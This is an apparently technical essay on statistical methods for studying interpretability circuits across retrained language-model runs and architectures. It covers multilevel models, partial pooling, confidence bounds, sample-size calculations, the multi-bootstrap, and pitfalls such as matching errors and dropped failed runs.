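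Trott made the same choice in his study of previous-token heads. He fitted separate mixed models for when the attention first rose, how steeply it rose and how high it peaked. Each had the logarithm of model size as a fixed effect and seed as a random intercept, so the onset model in lme4 notation is `onset ~ log_parameters + (1 | seed)`. This gives seed 3 of the 14-million-parameter Pythia and seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia the same deviation from the overall intercept.

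The two networks can't share initial weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes, but they could share a data order. Van der Wal and colleagues released pre-shuffled training data for each seed, which suggests that models of every size with a given seed were trained on the same sequences, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

Tang and colleagues developed a test that could settle this. A network's embedding has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and early in training the rows for tokens the network hasn't seen stay the same. The list of unchanged rows is therefore a fingerprint of the text the network has read. All Pythia sizes use the same tokens, so researchers could compare these lists across model sizes.

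Seed labels aren't reliable on their own. Tang and colleagues found that the three data-seed runs of Pythia-160M, which were supposed to follow the same data orders as the full runs with the same seed numbers, don't. The weight-seed runs became repeats of the original because something reset their weights after the first step. By the end of training they were nevertheless as far from the original as runs with another data order, probably because the optimiser kept a trace of the discarded weights' gradients. A multilevel model should therefore treat the weight-seed runs as further runs of the original seed.

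How seeds are grouped hardly matters for Trott's results. Each run contributes one onset, so the residual already contains the run's own deviation. If sharing a seed number doesn't make runs more alike, the estimated seed variance will be close to zero and the model becomes an ordinary regression. The grouping would matter a lot with 200 prompts per run, because `(1 | seed)` alone would merge four different networks into one group and treat the remaining differences between them as independent noise on every prompt, which would make the standard errors too small.

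Where runs do share a data order, the model can include both effects:

```
effect ~ architecture + (1 | data_order) + (1 | architecture:run)
           + (1 | prompt)
```

Michaelov and colleagues' 18 networks would suit this formula, since the same six data orders served all three architectures.

### Partial pooling

We may also want an estimate for one particular run. We could use its own average and ignore the other runs, or use the architecture's average and ignore what we know about this one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies hierarchical models to language-model evaluations, describes partial pooling as a path between these extremes. The estimate is the architecture's average plus a fraction of the run's deviation from it. In the invented example, with n prompts, the fraction is

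w = 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.042/n)

Suppose the architecture's average is 0.40 and one run's average is 0.50. With 200 prompts, w is 97% and the estimate for that run is 0.497. With ten prompts, w is 59% and the estimate falls to 0.459, because much of the apparent difference is probably luck with the prompts.

A common mistake is to train ten copies of a model and study only the one with the clearest circuit. That run was probably partly lucky on the test prompts. Partial pooling corrects for the luck, but not for the run's real peculiarities, which won't carry over to a new run. With 200 prompts, our best estimate is 0.497 for this run but still 0.40 for a new run of the same architecture.

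Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured both parts of this gap in a different setting. Automated research agents test an idea by writing a program, and another program for the same idea may score differently. The nested model is

Y_ijk = μ_i + M_ij + R_ijk

where μ_i is the quality of idea i, M_ij is the deviation of program j, and R_ijk is the deviation of training seed k. An idea corresponds to our architecture, a program to our run, and a training seed to repeated measurement of one run. With J programs per idea and K seeds per program, the error variance of an idea's average is σ²_M/J + σ²_R/(JK). Extra seeds reduce only the second part, just as extra prompts don't reduce the variance between runs.

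The experiments covered 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks and used two ways of having an AI model write the programs. In the largest group of tasks, the accuracy of programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A program usually had the same accuracy with all three training seeds.

Ning and colleagues chose the best-scoring program on one part of the data, then tested it on another part alongside new programs for the same idea. The chosen program's advantage over the baseline shrank by 0.24 points with one way of writing programs and 0.68 with the other. Part of that drop was luck that partial pooling would remove, although the second test also used more training data. The chosen program still beat the new ones by 0.38 and 0.45 points. This remaining advantage was a real difference between programs, so keeping it would require reusing the code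 rather than implementing the idea again.

A few tasks produced most of this advantage, which was only 0.02 to 0.03 points on the typical task. The distinction is still right for circuits. A circuit found in the best of ten runs is good evidence about that run's weights, but the other nine runs are better evidence about the architecture.

### Present or absent

Some findings are yes-or-no, such as whether a run contains an induction head at all. A normal distribution fits these badly, since it could predict a probability above 1. The logistic version applies the same terms to the log-odds. If q is the probability that a search finds the head in a given run,

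log(q / (1 − q)) = μ + A_a + R_ar

```
glmer(found ~ 1 + (1 | architecture) + (1 | architecture:run),
      family = binomial)
```

Estimating the run term requires searching each run several times, for example with different prompts. If each run is searched only once, we can't distinguish a run in which the search would always find the head from one in which it happened to succeed, so the formula should include only the architecture term.

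Averages are harder to interpret because probability is not a linear function of log-odds. Suppose every run of architecture X has log-odds of 1.39, which is a probability of 80%. Half the runs of architecture Y have log-odds of 3.39 and half have −0.61, which are probabilities of 97% and 35%. The two architectures have the same average log-odds, but the average probability for Y is only 66%. The average log-odds describe a run in the middle of the distribution, while the average probability is how often a search of a random run will succeed.

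In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) model the scores that language models give as judges. They find that simply averaging the scores can lead to inconsistent conclusions about which group of items is better, because the response is nonlinear.

For plain counts, such as "nine of ten runs have the head", a beta-binomial model is simpler. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to combine success rates from related groups of tasks. For circuits, each architecture would have its own probability that a run has the head, drawn from a beta distribution with mean m and strength v. After finding the head in s of n runs, the estimate of that probability is (mv + s)/(v + n).

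If m is 0.7 and v is 5, finding the head in the only run gives 4.5/6, or 75%. Finding it in ten out of ten runs gives 13.5/15, or 90%. The raw rate is 100% in both cases, so it predicts the next run poorly, especially after only one run.

### When there are only a few architectures

Training ten runs of each of 20 architectures takes a lot of compute, so most studies will have only two or three architectures, which is very few for estimating a variance. If the invented example had three architectures with two runs each, the standard method would estimate the architecture variance as exactly zero about one time in five, even though the true standard deviation between architectures is 0.10. A reader could easily mistake an estimate of zero for proof that architecture doesn't matter.

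One remedy is to make architecture a fixed effect, as in `effect ~ architecture + (1 | architecture:run) + (1 | prompt)`. The model then estimates the differences between the named architectures instead of treating them as a sample from a larger population. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses fixed effects for its language models and random effects for participants and questions. Fixed effects are usually the better choice for two or three architectures, but they can't support claims about architectures in general, and they still require several runs of each architecture.

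The other remedy is a Bayesian model with a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values without determining the estimate. lme4 has no priors, but the R package brms accepts almost the same formulas. The fall in probability in our example can't plausibly vary by much more than a few tenths, so a reasonable prior for the standard deviation between architectures is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.2, which has 95% of its probability below 0.39. In brms this is written `prior(normal(0, 0.2), class = "sd")`, and brms removes the negative half automatically.

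*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used brms to model success or failure on five laboratory tasks, a problem of similar size. It compared models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them, and cross-validation favoured a pooled one. Five groups are few, and with three architectures the prior will noticeably influence the answer, so researchers should repeat the analysis with prior scales of, say, 0.1 and 0.4 and report all the results. If the conclusion changes, the data were too weak to support it.

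### Multilevel models in interpretability so far

The closest published examples concern SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and saved ten snapshots of every training run. The analysis splits the variance in each benchmark score into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run. A study of architectures needs the same nested structure, but these SAEs were all trained on the same language model, so the seeds are analysis seeds.

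Only seven of the 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. That is about as many as random rankings would produce, since three random picks from four variants all differ 37.5% of the time. A researcher who ran only one seed would have found a best variant on every metric, without being able to tell that most of those results were due to chance.

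*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used a random-effects model to study automatic scoring of SAE features, where one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. The study varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and its wording. Together these choices accounted for more variance than the SAE's architecture did on all four metrics and both language models.

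On Pythia-160M, one metric had an intraclass correlation of 0.86 when only the wording changed, so features that scored well with one wording tended to score well with another. When the draw of examples changed, the correlation was −0.02, so a feature's score with one draw did not predict its score with another.

The comparison with architecture is harder to interpret. They used three SAEs for each language model, one of each design, so the architecture variance also includes any effect of the SAE's training seed. This makes the variance estimate more likely to be too high than too low, which supports their conclusion, but an estimate from three SAEs is very uncertain. The shares also describe single features. As in the invented example, architecture can account for a small share of the variance between single scores but a large share of the variance between averages over hundreds of features.

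For interventions on the language model itself, the nearest precedent is *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It tests whether grammatical mechanisms found in one language also work in others. The fixed effects are model size, how much the two languages differ in structure, and the interaction between these. The random effects are:

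```
(1 | train_lang) + (1 | eval_lang) + (1 | model)
```

The design is crossed because each model appears with many language pairs. The model term keeps the analysis from treating repeated results from a few unusual models as independent observations. But if each model contributes only one set of weights, this term combines A and R, and adding languages won't separate them.

No published study seems to have fitted the full model to circuits in retrained copies of several architectures. Bali and colleagues' 24 smaller configurations already have 50 public runs each. To fit the model to these runs, someone would only need to choose a head type and remove it in every run on the same prompts. Including the optimiser as a fixed effect would keep differences in weight decay from being counted as differences in architecture.

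## How many runs are needed, and where the model misleads

The number of runs needed depends on what a study claims. One run is enough to show that an architecture can produce a circuit. A study needs more runs to show that most runs have the circuit, or that one architecture relies on it more than another.

### When every run has the circuit

Suppose a search finds the same circuit in all n runs of an architecture. If a share p of all possible runs has the circuit, the chance of finding it n times in a row is pⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is less than 0.05^(1/n), so 0.05^(1/n) is a 95% lower confidence bound on p.

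| Runs, all with the circuit | Lower bound on the share of runs that have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |

Medical researchers use the mirror image of this formula for side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, show that if none of n patients has a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). They also use the formula to choose a sample size. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take the drug with an added treatment and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%.

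In all five retrained GPT-2 copies that He and colleagues studied, the best pair of heads had one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. By this bound, that result is compatible with as few as 55% of runs having this layout. Even that figure is too optimistic, because the bound assumes that someone chose the description before looking at the runs.

Rare exceptions take many runs to find. If one run in ten lacks the circuit, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include no exceptions, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only one run in a hundred lacks the circuit, it takes 299.

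A single exception also lowers the bound considerably, from 74% when all ten runs have the circuit to 61% when nine do. Before counting an exception, a researcher should repeat the search on that run with other prompts, because the first search may have missed the circuit.

Comparing two architectures this way is even harder. If the circuit appears in all ten runs of one architecture and seven of ten runs of another, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the circuit appeared in five or fewer of the second architecture's runs.

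### Runs, prompts and repeats

Measuring how strongly a network depends on a circuit gives more information per run than recording whether the circuit is there. Let V be the variance of one run's average around its architecture's true average. With P prompts and K repeats of each measurement,

V = σ²_run + σ²_run×prompt / P + σ²_residual / (P × K)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two architectures at the 5% level, each architecture needs about

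n = 15.7 × V / δ²

runs. In the invented example from the previous section, V was 0.00621 with 200 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore takes ten runs of each architecture, and detecting 0.05 takes 39. Using 10,000 prompts instead of 200 changes these numbers only to ten and 38, because σ²_run has no P under it. The formula treats the variances as known, and a t-test with about ten runs needs roughly one more.

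The same example shows what happens when researchers spread 2,000 measurements over different numbers of runs:

| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error of the architecture's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.012 |

Extra runs can't replace extra prompts either, if the claim is about prompts in general. A small set of prompts may happen to favour one architecture, and every run uses the same set. If the architecture-by-prompt variance were 0.01 and the study used 20 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two architectures would be 0.032 even with unlimited runs.

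### A worked case from reinforcement learning

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated all these components for agents that search a small grid for a red ball and see only the part of the grid in front of them. The study compared an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, with an MLP, which reacts only to its current view. Reveron-Fonseca trained both architectures with the same 30 seeds, tested every network on the same 64 maps, and replayed each test three times with new random choices. The maps correspond to prompts and the replays to repeats.

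The LSTM succeeded 84.0% of the time and the MLP 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. About a quarter of the variance in this gap between seeds came from the randomness of a single evaluation, and the rest came from differences between the trained networks.

Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task, which mainly required at least 75% success at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and evaluation noise made up 76% of its variance. The table gives the number of seeds needed to detect a true gap of each size:

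| Measure | Evaluations per run | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Success rate | 3 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 1 | 24 | 93 | 369 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 3 | 12 | 46 | 183 |

Repeating the evaluation halves the number of seeds needed for the verdict but barely reduces the number needed for the success rate. Based on the published variances, detecting a 5-point gap in success rate would still require about 32 seeds, even with unlimited repeats.

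The comparison makes the verdict look somewhat worse than it is, because a ten-point gap in the verdict is not equivalent to a ten-point gap in success. A 25-point gap in success became an 87-point gap in the verdict, where 26 of 30 LSTM runs acquired the task and no MLP runs did. A gap that large is easy to detect with a few seeds. But a threshold hides differences between architectures on the same side of it, so the continuous score is still safer to report.

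Giving both architectures the same seeds doesn't seem to have made the comparison more precise. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If the paired runs were unrelated, the difference between their success rates would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the published interval implies about 12.2. We would expect this when two architectures share a seed number but can't share their starting weights.

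The choice of maps limits how far the result generalises. With 64 maps, the variance between maps alone makes the estimate of the MLP's success on new maps uncertain by about 7.4 points either way, however many seeds are run. Estimating it to within 5 points would take at least 140 maps.

Running more seeds also doesn't explain why one architecture does better than another. The LSTM was 3.9 times larger than the MLP, and it could also keep track of time, which matters because the reward shrinks with every step. In a second experiment, an MLP of the LSTM's size that received the time as an extra input came within 3.3 points of the LSTM, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time.

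These numbers come from one task and networks with at most about 11,000 parameters, so researchers studying language models should not reuse the figure of 11 seeds. They can reuse the procedure, which is to train a few pilot runs, repeat some of the measurements, estimate the variances and then calculate how many runs the main study needs.

### The multi-bootstrap

All these calculations rely on roughly normal variation. Sellam and colleagues released a method with their BERT runs that doesn't assume a particular distribution. Their multi-bootstrap starts from a table of scores with a row for each test example and a column for each run:

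1. Draw as many runs as the table has, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw as many examples as the table has, in the same way.
3. Average the scores for the drawn runs on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages gives an interval.

If each pretraining run has several fine-tuned copies, the method averages over the copies first, so that they don't count as separate runs.

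To compare two training methods, researchers calculate the difference between their averages in each round. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign. In a paired design, both methods start from the same pretrained networks, so each round uses the same runs and examples for both. In an unpaired design, such as a comparison of two architectures, each round uses the same examples for both but draws the runs separately for each.

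The earlier finding that further training on pronoun-swapped text reduced gender bias came from a paired design. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new BERT networks on the swapped text from the start, which called for an unpaired one. The bias score was 0.192 for the new networks and 0.256 for those that had only had the further training. Whether the difference looks real depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

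| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations in the test only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who ignored the choice of occupations would have reported a clear improvement. The p-values also imply that the 60 occupations contributed more uncertainty than the runs did, so a longer list of occupations would have reduced it more than a 26th run.

The method works well only with many runs and many examples. Five runs allow only 126 different resamples, and the intervals tend to be too narrow. The method fails when every run has the circuit, because the circuit then appears in 100% of runs in every resample. The exact lower bound for five runs is 55%.

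### Too few architectures

Estimating a variance from two or three groups is difficult for any kind of group, not only architectures. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated the heights of plants on two to eight mountains, 5,000 times for each number of mountains. With fewer than five mountains, the estimated variance between them was too low on average and often exactly zero. Discarding the zeros made the estimates worse, because the remaining ones were too high.

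Rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups range from five in ecology to 30 or more in sociology. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend at least eight. With fewer, they would still start with random effects and switch to fixed effects only if the software estimates a variance of zero. That advice suits studies that estimate the average effect of another variable, such as temperature. But in a study of seed and architecture, the variance estimate is the result, and switching to fixed effects removes it.

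The table shows how uncertain an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 is, assuming normal variation and negligible measurement error:

| Architectures, or runs of one architecture | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

Even ten runs leave the size of the seed effect uncertain by a factor of more than two. If the run-to-run variance is about the same in each architecture, pooling the runs improves the estimate, and three architectures with ten runs each give nearly as good an estimate of that variance as 28 runs of one architecture. A comparable improvement in the estimate of the variance between architectures requires testing more architectures.

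### Runs that form two groups

The multilevel model assumes that runs scatter around their architecture's average. Suppose removing a head has an effect of 0.50 in 80% of an architecture's runs and no effect in the other 20%, which solve the task another way. The average effect is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.20. A normal distribution with these values makes 0.40 the most likely effect, although no run has it. Partial pooling would also pull every run's estimate towards 0.40.

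A mixture model describes such runs better. Each run has a probability π of belonging to the successful group, and each group has its own average and spread. An architecture can then change π, the size of the effect among successful runs, or both. Zhao and colleagues separate these two changes for their addition networks by counting any run with more than 20% accuracy as a success. Both the share of successes and their average accuracy generally rose as the networks grew.

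The smaller group is easy to miss. In the invented architecture, there is a 33% chance that five runs all depend on the head, and an 11% chance that ten runs do. Even if eight of ten runs fall in one group, the 95% interval for π extends from 44% to 97%.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) studies small models trained to imitate larger ones. Some runs of one training recipe collapsed, so its standard deviation across seeds was 22.1 percentage points. The paper notes that a single seed could have made this recipe look like either a tie with the baseline or a catastrophic failure. Two other recipes had no collapses in four seeds each, and the paper calls them stable. That conclusion is premature, because four good runs are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

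### Forty-five pairs from ten runs

Many studies of retrained copies report similarity scores for pairs of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run lowers nine scores.

A simple model gives the score for runs i and j as s_ij = m + u_i + u_j + e_ij, where u is how similar a run tends to be to all the others and e belongs to that pair alone. The variance of the average over all pairs of n runs is

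4σ²_u / n + 2σ²_e / (n(n − 1))

If both variances are 0.001, the standard error with ten runs is 0.021, but treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.008. In the R package brms, the term `(1 | mm(run1, run2))` gives each run one deviation that applies to every pair it belongs to. Researchers can also bootstrap the runs instead of the pairs, but they should leave out any pair that compares a run with itself, since its score is automatically perfect.

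Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, where they transferred refusal directions and other tools between 11 released language models through a linear map between the residual streams. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, a transferred refusal direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own (95% interval 37% to 70%, from resampling models). Intervals computed this way were two to three times wider than those from resampling pairs, so the 110 ordered pairs carried about as much information as 12 to 28 independent ones.

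Comparing every run with a single anchor, as Bali and colleagues did, gives a less precise estimate than comparing all pairs. With 50 runs and the same variances of 0.001, the standard error is 0.032 for the 49 comparisons with one anchor and 0.009 for all 1,225 pairs.

### Matching errors that look like seed variance

To compare a head's effect across runs, researchers must first identify its counterpart in each run, and any matching errors are counted as run variance. In the invented example, the true run variance is 0.006 and the average effect is 0.40. Suppose the matching picks the wrong head in one run out of ten, and removing the wrong head has no effect. The average falls to 0.36 and the run variance rises to about 0.020, twice the architecture variance of 0.010. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the seed matters more than the architecture.

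Matching errors can also look like an effect of architecture. A network with more heads per layer has more heads that could be matched wrongly, so its measured effect may be smaller even if the right head matters just as much.

Repeating the match with different prompts shows how often the chosen head changes. If researchers redo the match for every repeat, variation from unstable choices goes into the residual instead of the run variance. A match that is wrong in every repeat will still look like a property of the run. Researchers can check for this by comparing the chosen head's effect with the effects of the next-best candidates.

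Agreement between runs also needs to be compared with how well a single model agrees with itself when measured twice. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, listed the eight tokens that most strongly activate each hidden unit of a language model, then made the lists again from other texts. The two lists for a unit agreed 64% of the time when each was made from eight texts, and 86% of the time when each was made from 96. A researcher who found 60% agreement between retrained copies using eight texts would therefore have almost no evidence that the copies differ.

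### Leaving out failed runs

Oskin trained the GPT-2 small architecture with eight seeds. Five runs reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. To gauge how interpretable the networks were, Oskin then measured how well a unit's weights predict which tokens activate it.

| Runs | Average score | Range | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that converged | 35.5% | 33.6% to 38.4% | 3.2 |
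| All eight | 39.5% | 33.6% to 49.2% | 39.0 |

All three failed runs look more interpretable than any successful one. Their early layers use far fewer independent directions, so there is less variety to predict. Including the failures multiplies the variance between seeds by 12. According to Oskin, including even one would have shrunk a gap with another architecture by about a third.

A researcher could abuse this freedom by dropping the runs that spoil a result. Oskin separated the runs by quality alone, before computing any interpretability score, and published all eight. That is the right procedure, but the average over the five successful runs describes only networks that train successfully. A claim about the training recipe also has to include how often training fails. With five successes in eight runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is 24% to 91%.

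If runs of one architecture fail more often than runs of another, dropping the failed runs means comparing only the successful runs of the first with nearly all the runs of the second. A study should therefore report each architecture's failure rate and give its main result with and without the failed runs.

A mixture model with one group for failures won't always work. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine runs with identical settings produced a usable model, and the other four failed in different ways. One run's early layers collapsed to almost a single direction, while another's middle layers spread over far more directions than usual. The two failed runs in PolyPythias were more alike, but two runs are too few to define a group.

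### What cheaper runs can replace

The obvious objection is that nobody can afford ten runs of a large language model. Sellam and colleagues needed about 43,000 chip-hours for their 25 BERT runs, and BERT is tiny by current standards. But much of the work needs no new training, because several collections of retrained networks are already public:

| Collection | Runs | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
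| Sellam and colleagues | 25 of BERT | Seed variance | Only one architecture |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 at each of five Pythia sizes | Seed variance at different sizes | Only one family |
| Bali and colleagues | 50 of each of 24 small configurations | Seed and architecture together | At most eight layers |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 6 of each of three architectures | Transformers against other designs | Short training |

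Small models are good for testing methods and refuting claims of universality. They are less reliable for predicting how much large models vary, because variation can change in either direction with size. In Bali and colleagues' models, the least stable layers were less stable in deeper networks. But in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, only the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups; the 1.5-billion-parameter copies, trained on the same data, all relearned the multiple-choice format.

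Another way to save compute is to copy one partly trained network and finish training each copy on different data. Ten copies made after 90% of training use as much compute as 1.9 full runs. But networks diverge most easily early in training, so copies made this late will probably agree much more than separate runs would. Copying after 10% of training captures more of this divergence, but ten copies then take 9.1 full runs' worth of compute, which is little better than training ten networks separately. Late copies can show that a circuit is fragile, but they give only weak evidence that it would appear again in a new run.

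For a very expensive model, even one extra run is very useful for testing the claim that the circuit always appears. If half of all runs lack the circuit, a second run has an even chance of being one of them. If the second run does have the circuit, the lower bound on the share of runs with it rises only from 5% to 22%, so it is much easier to refute a claim about an architecture with two runs than to establish one.
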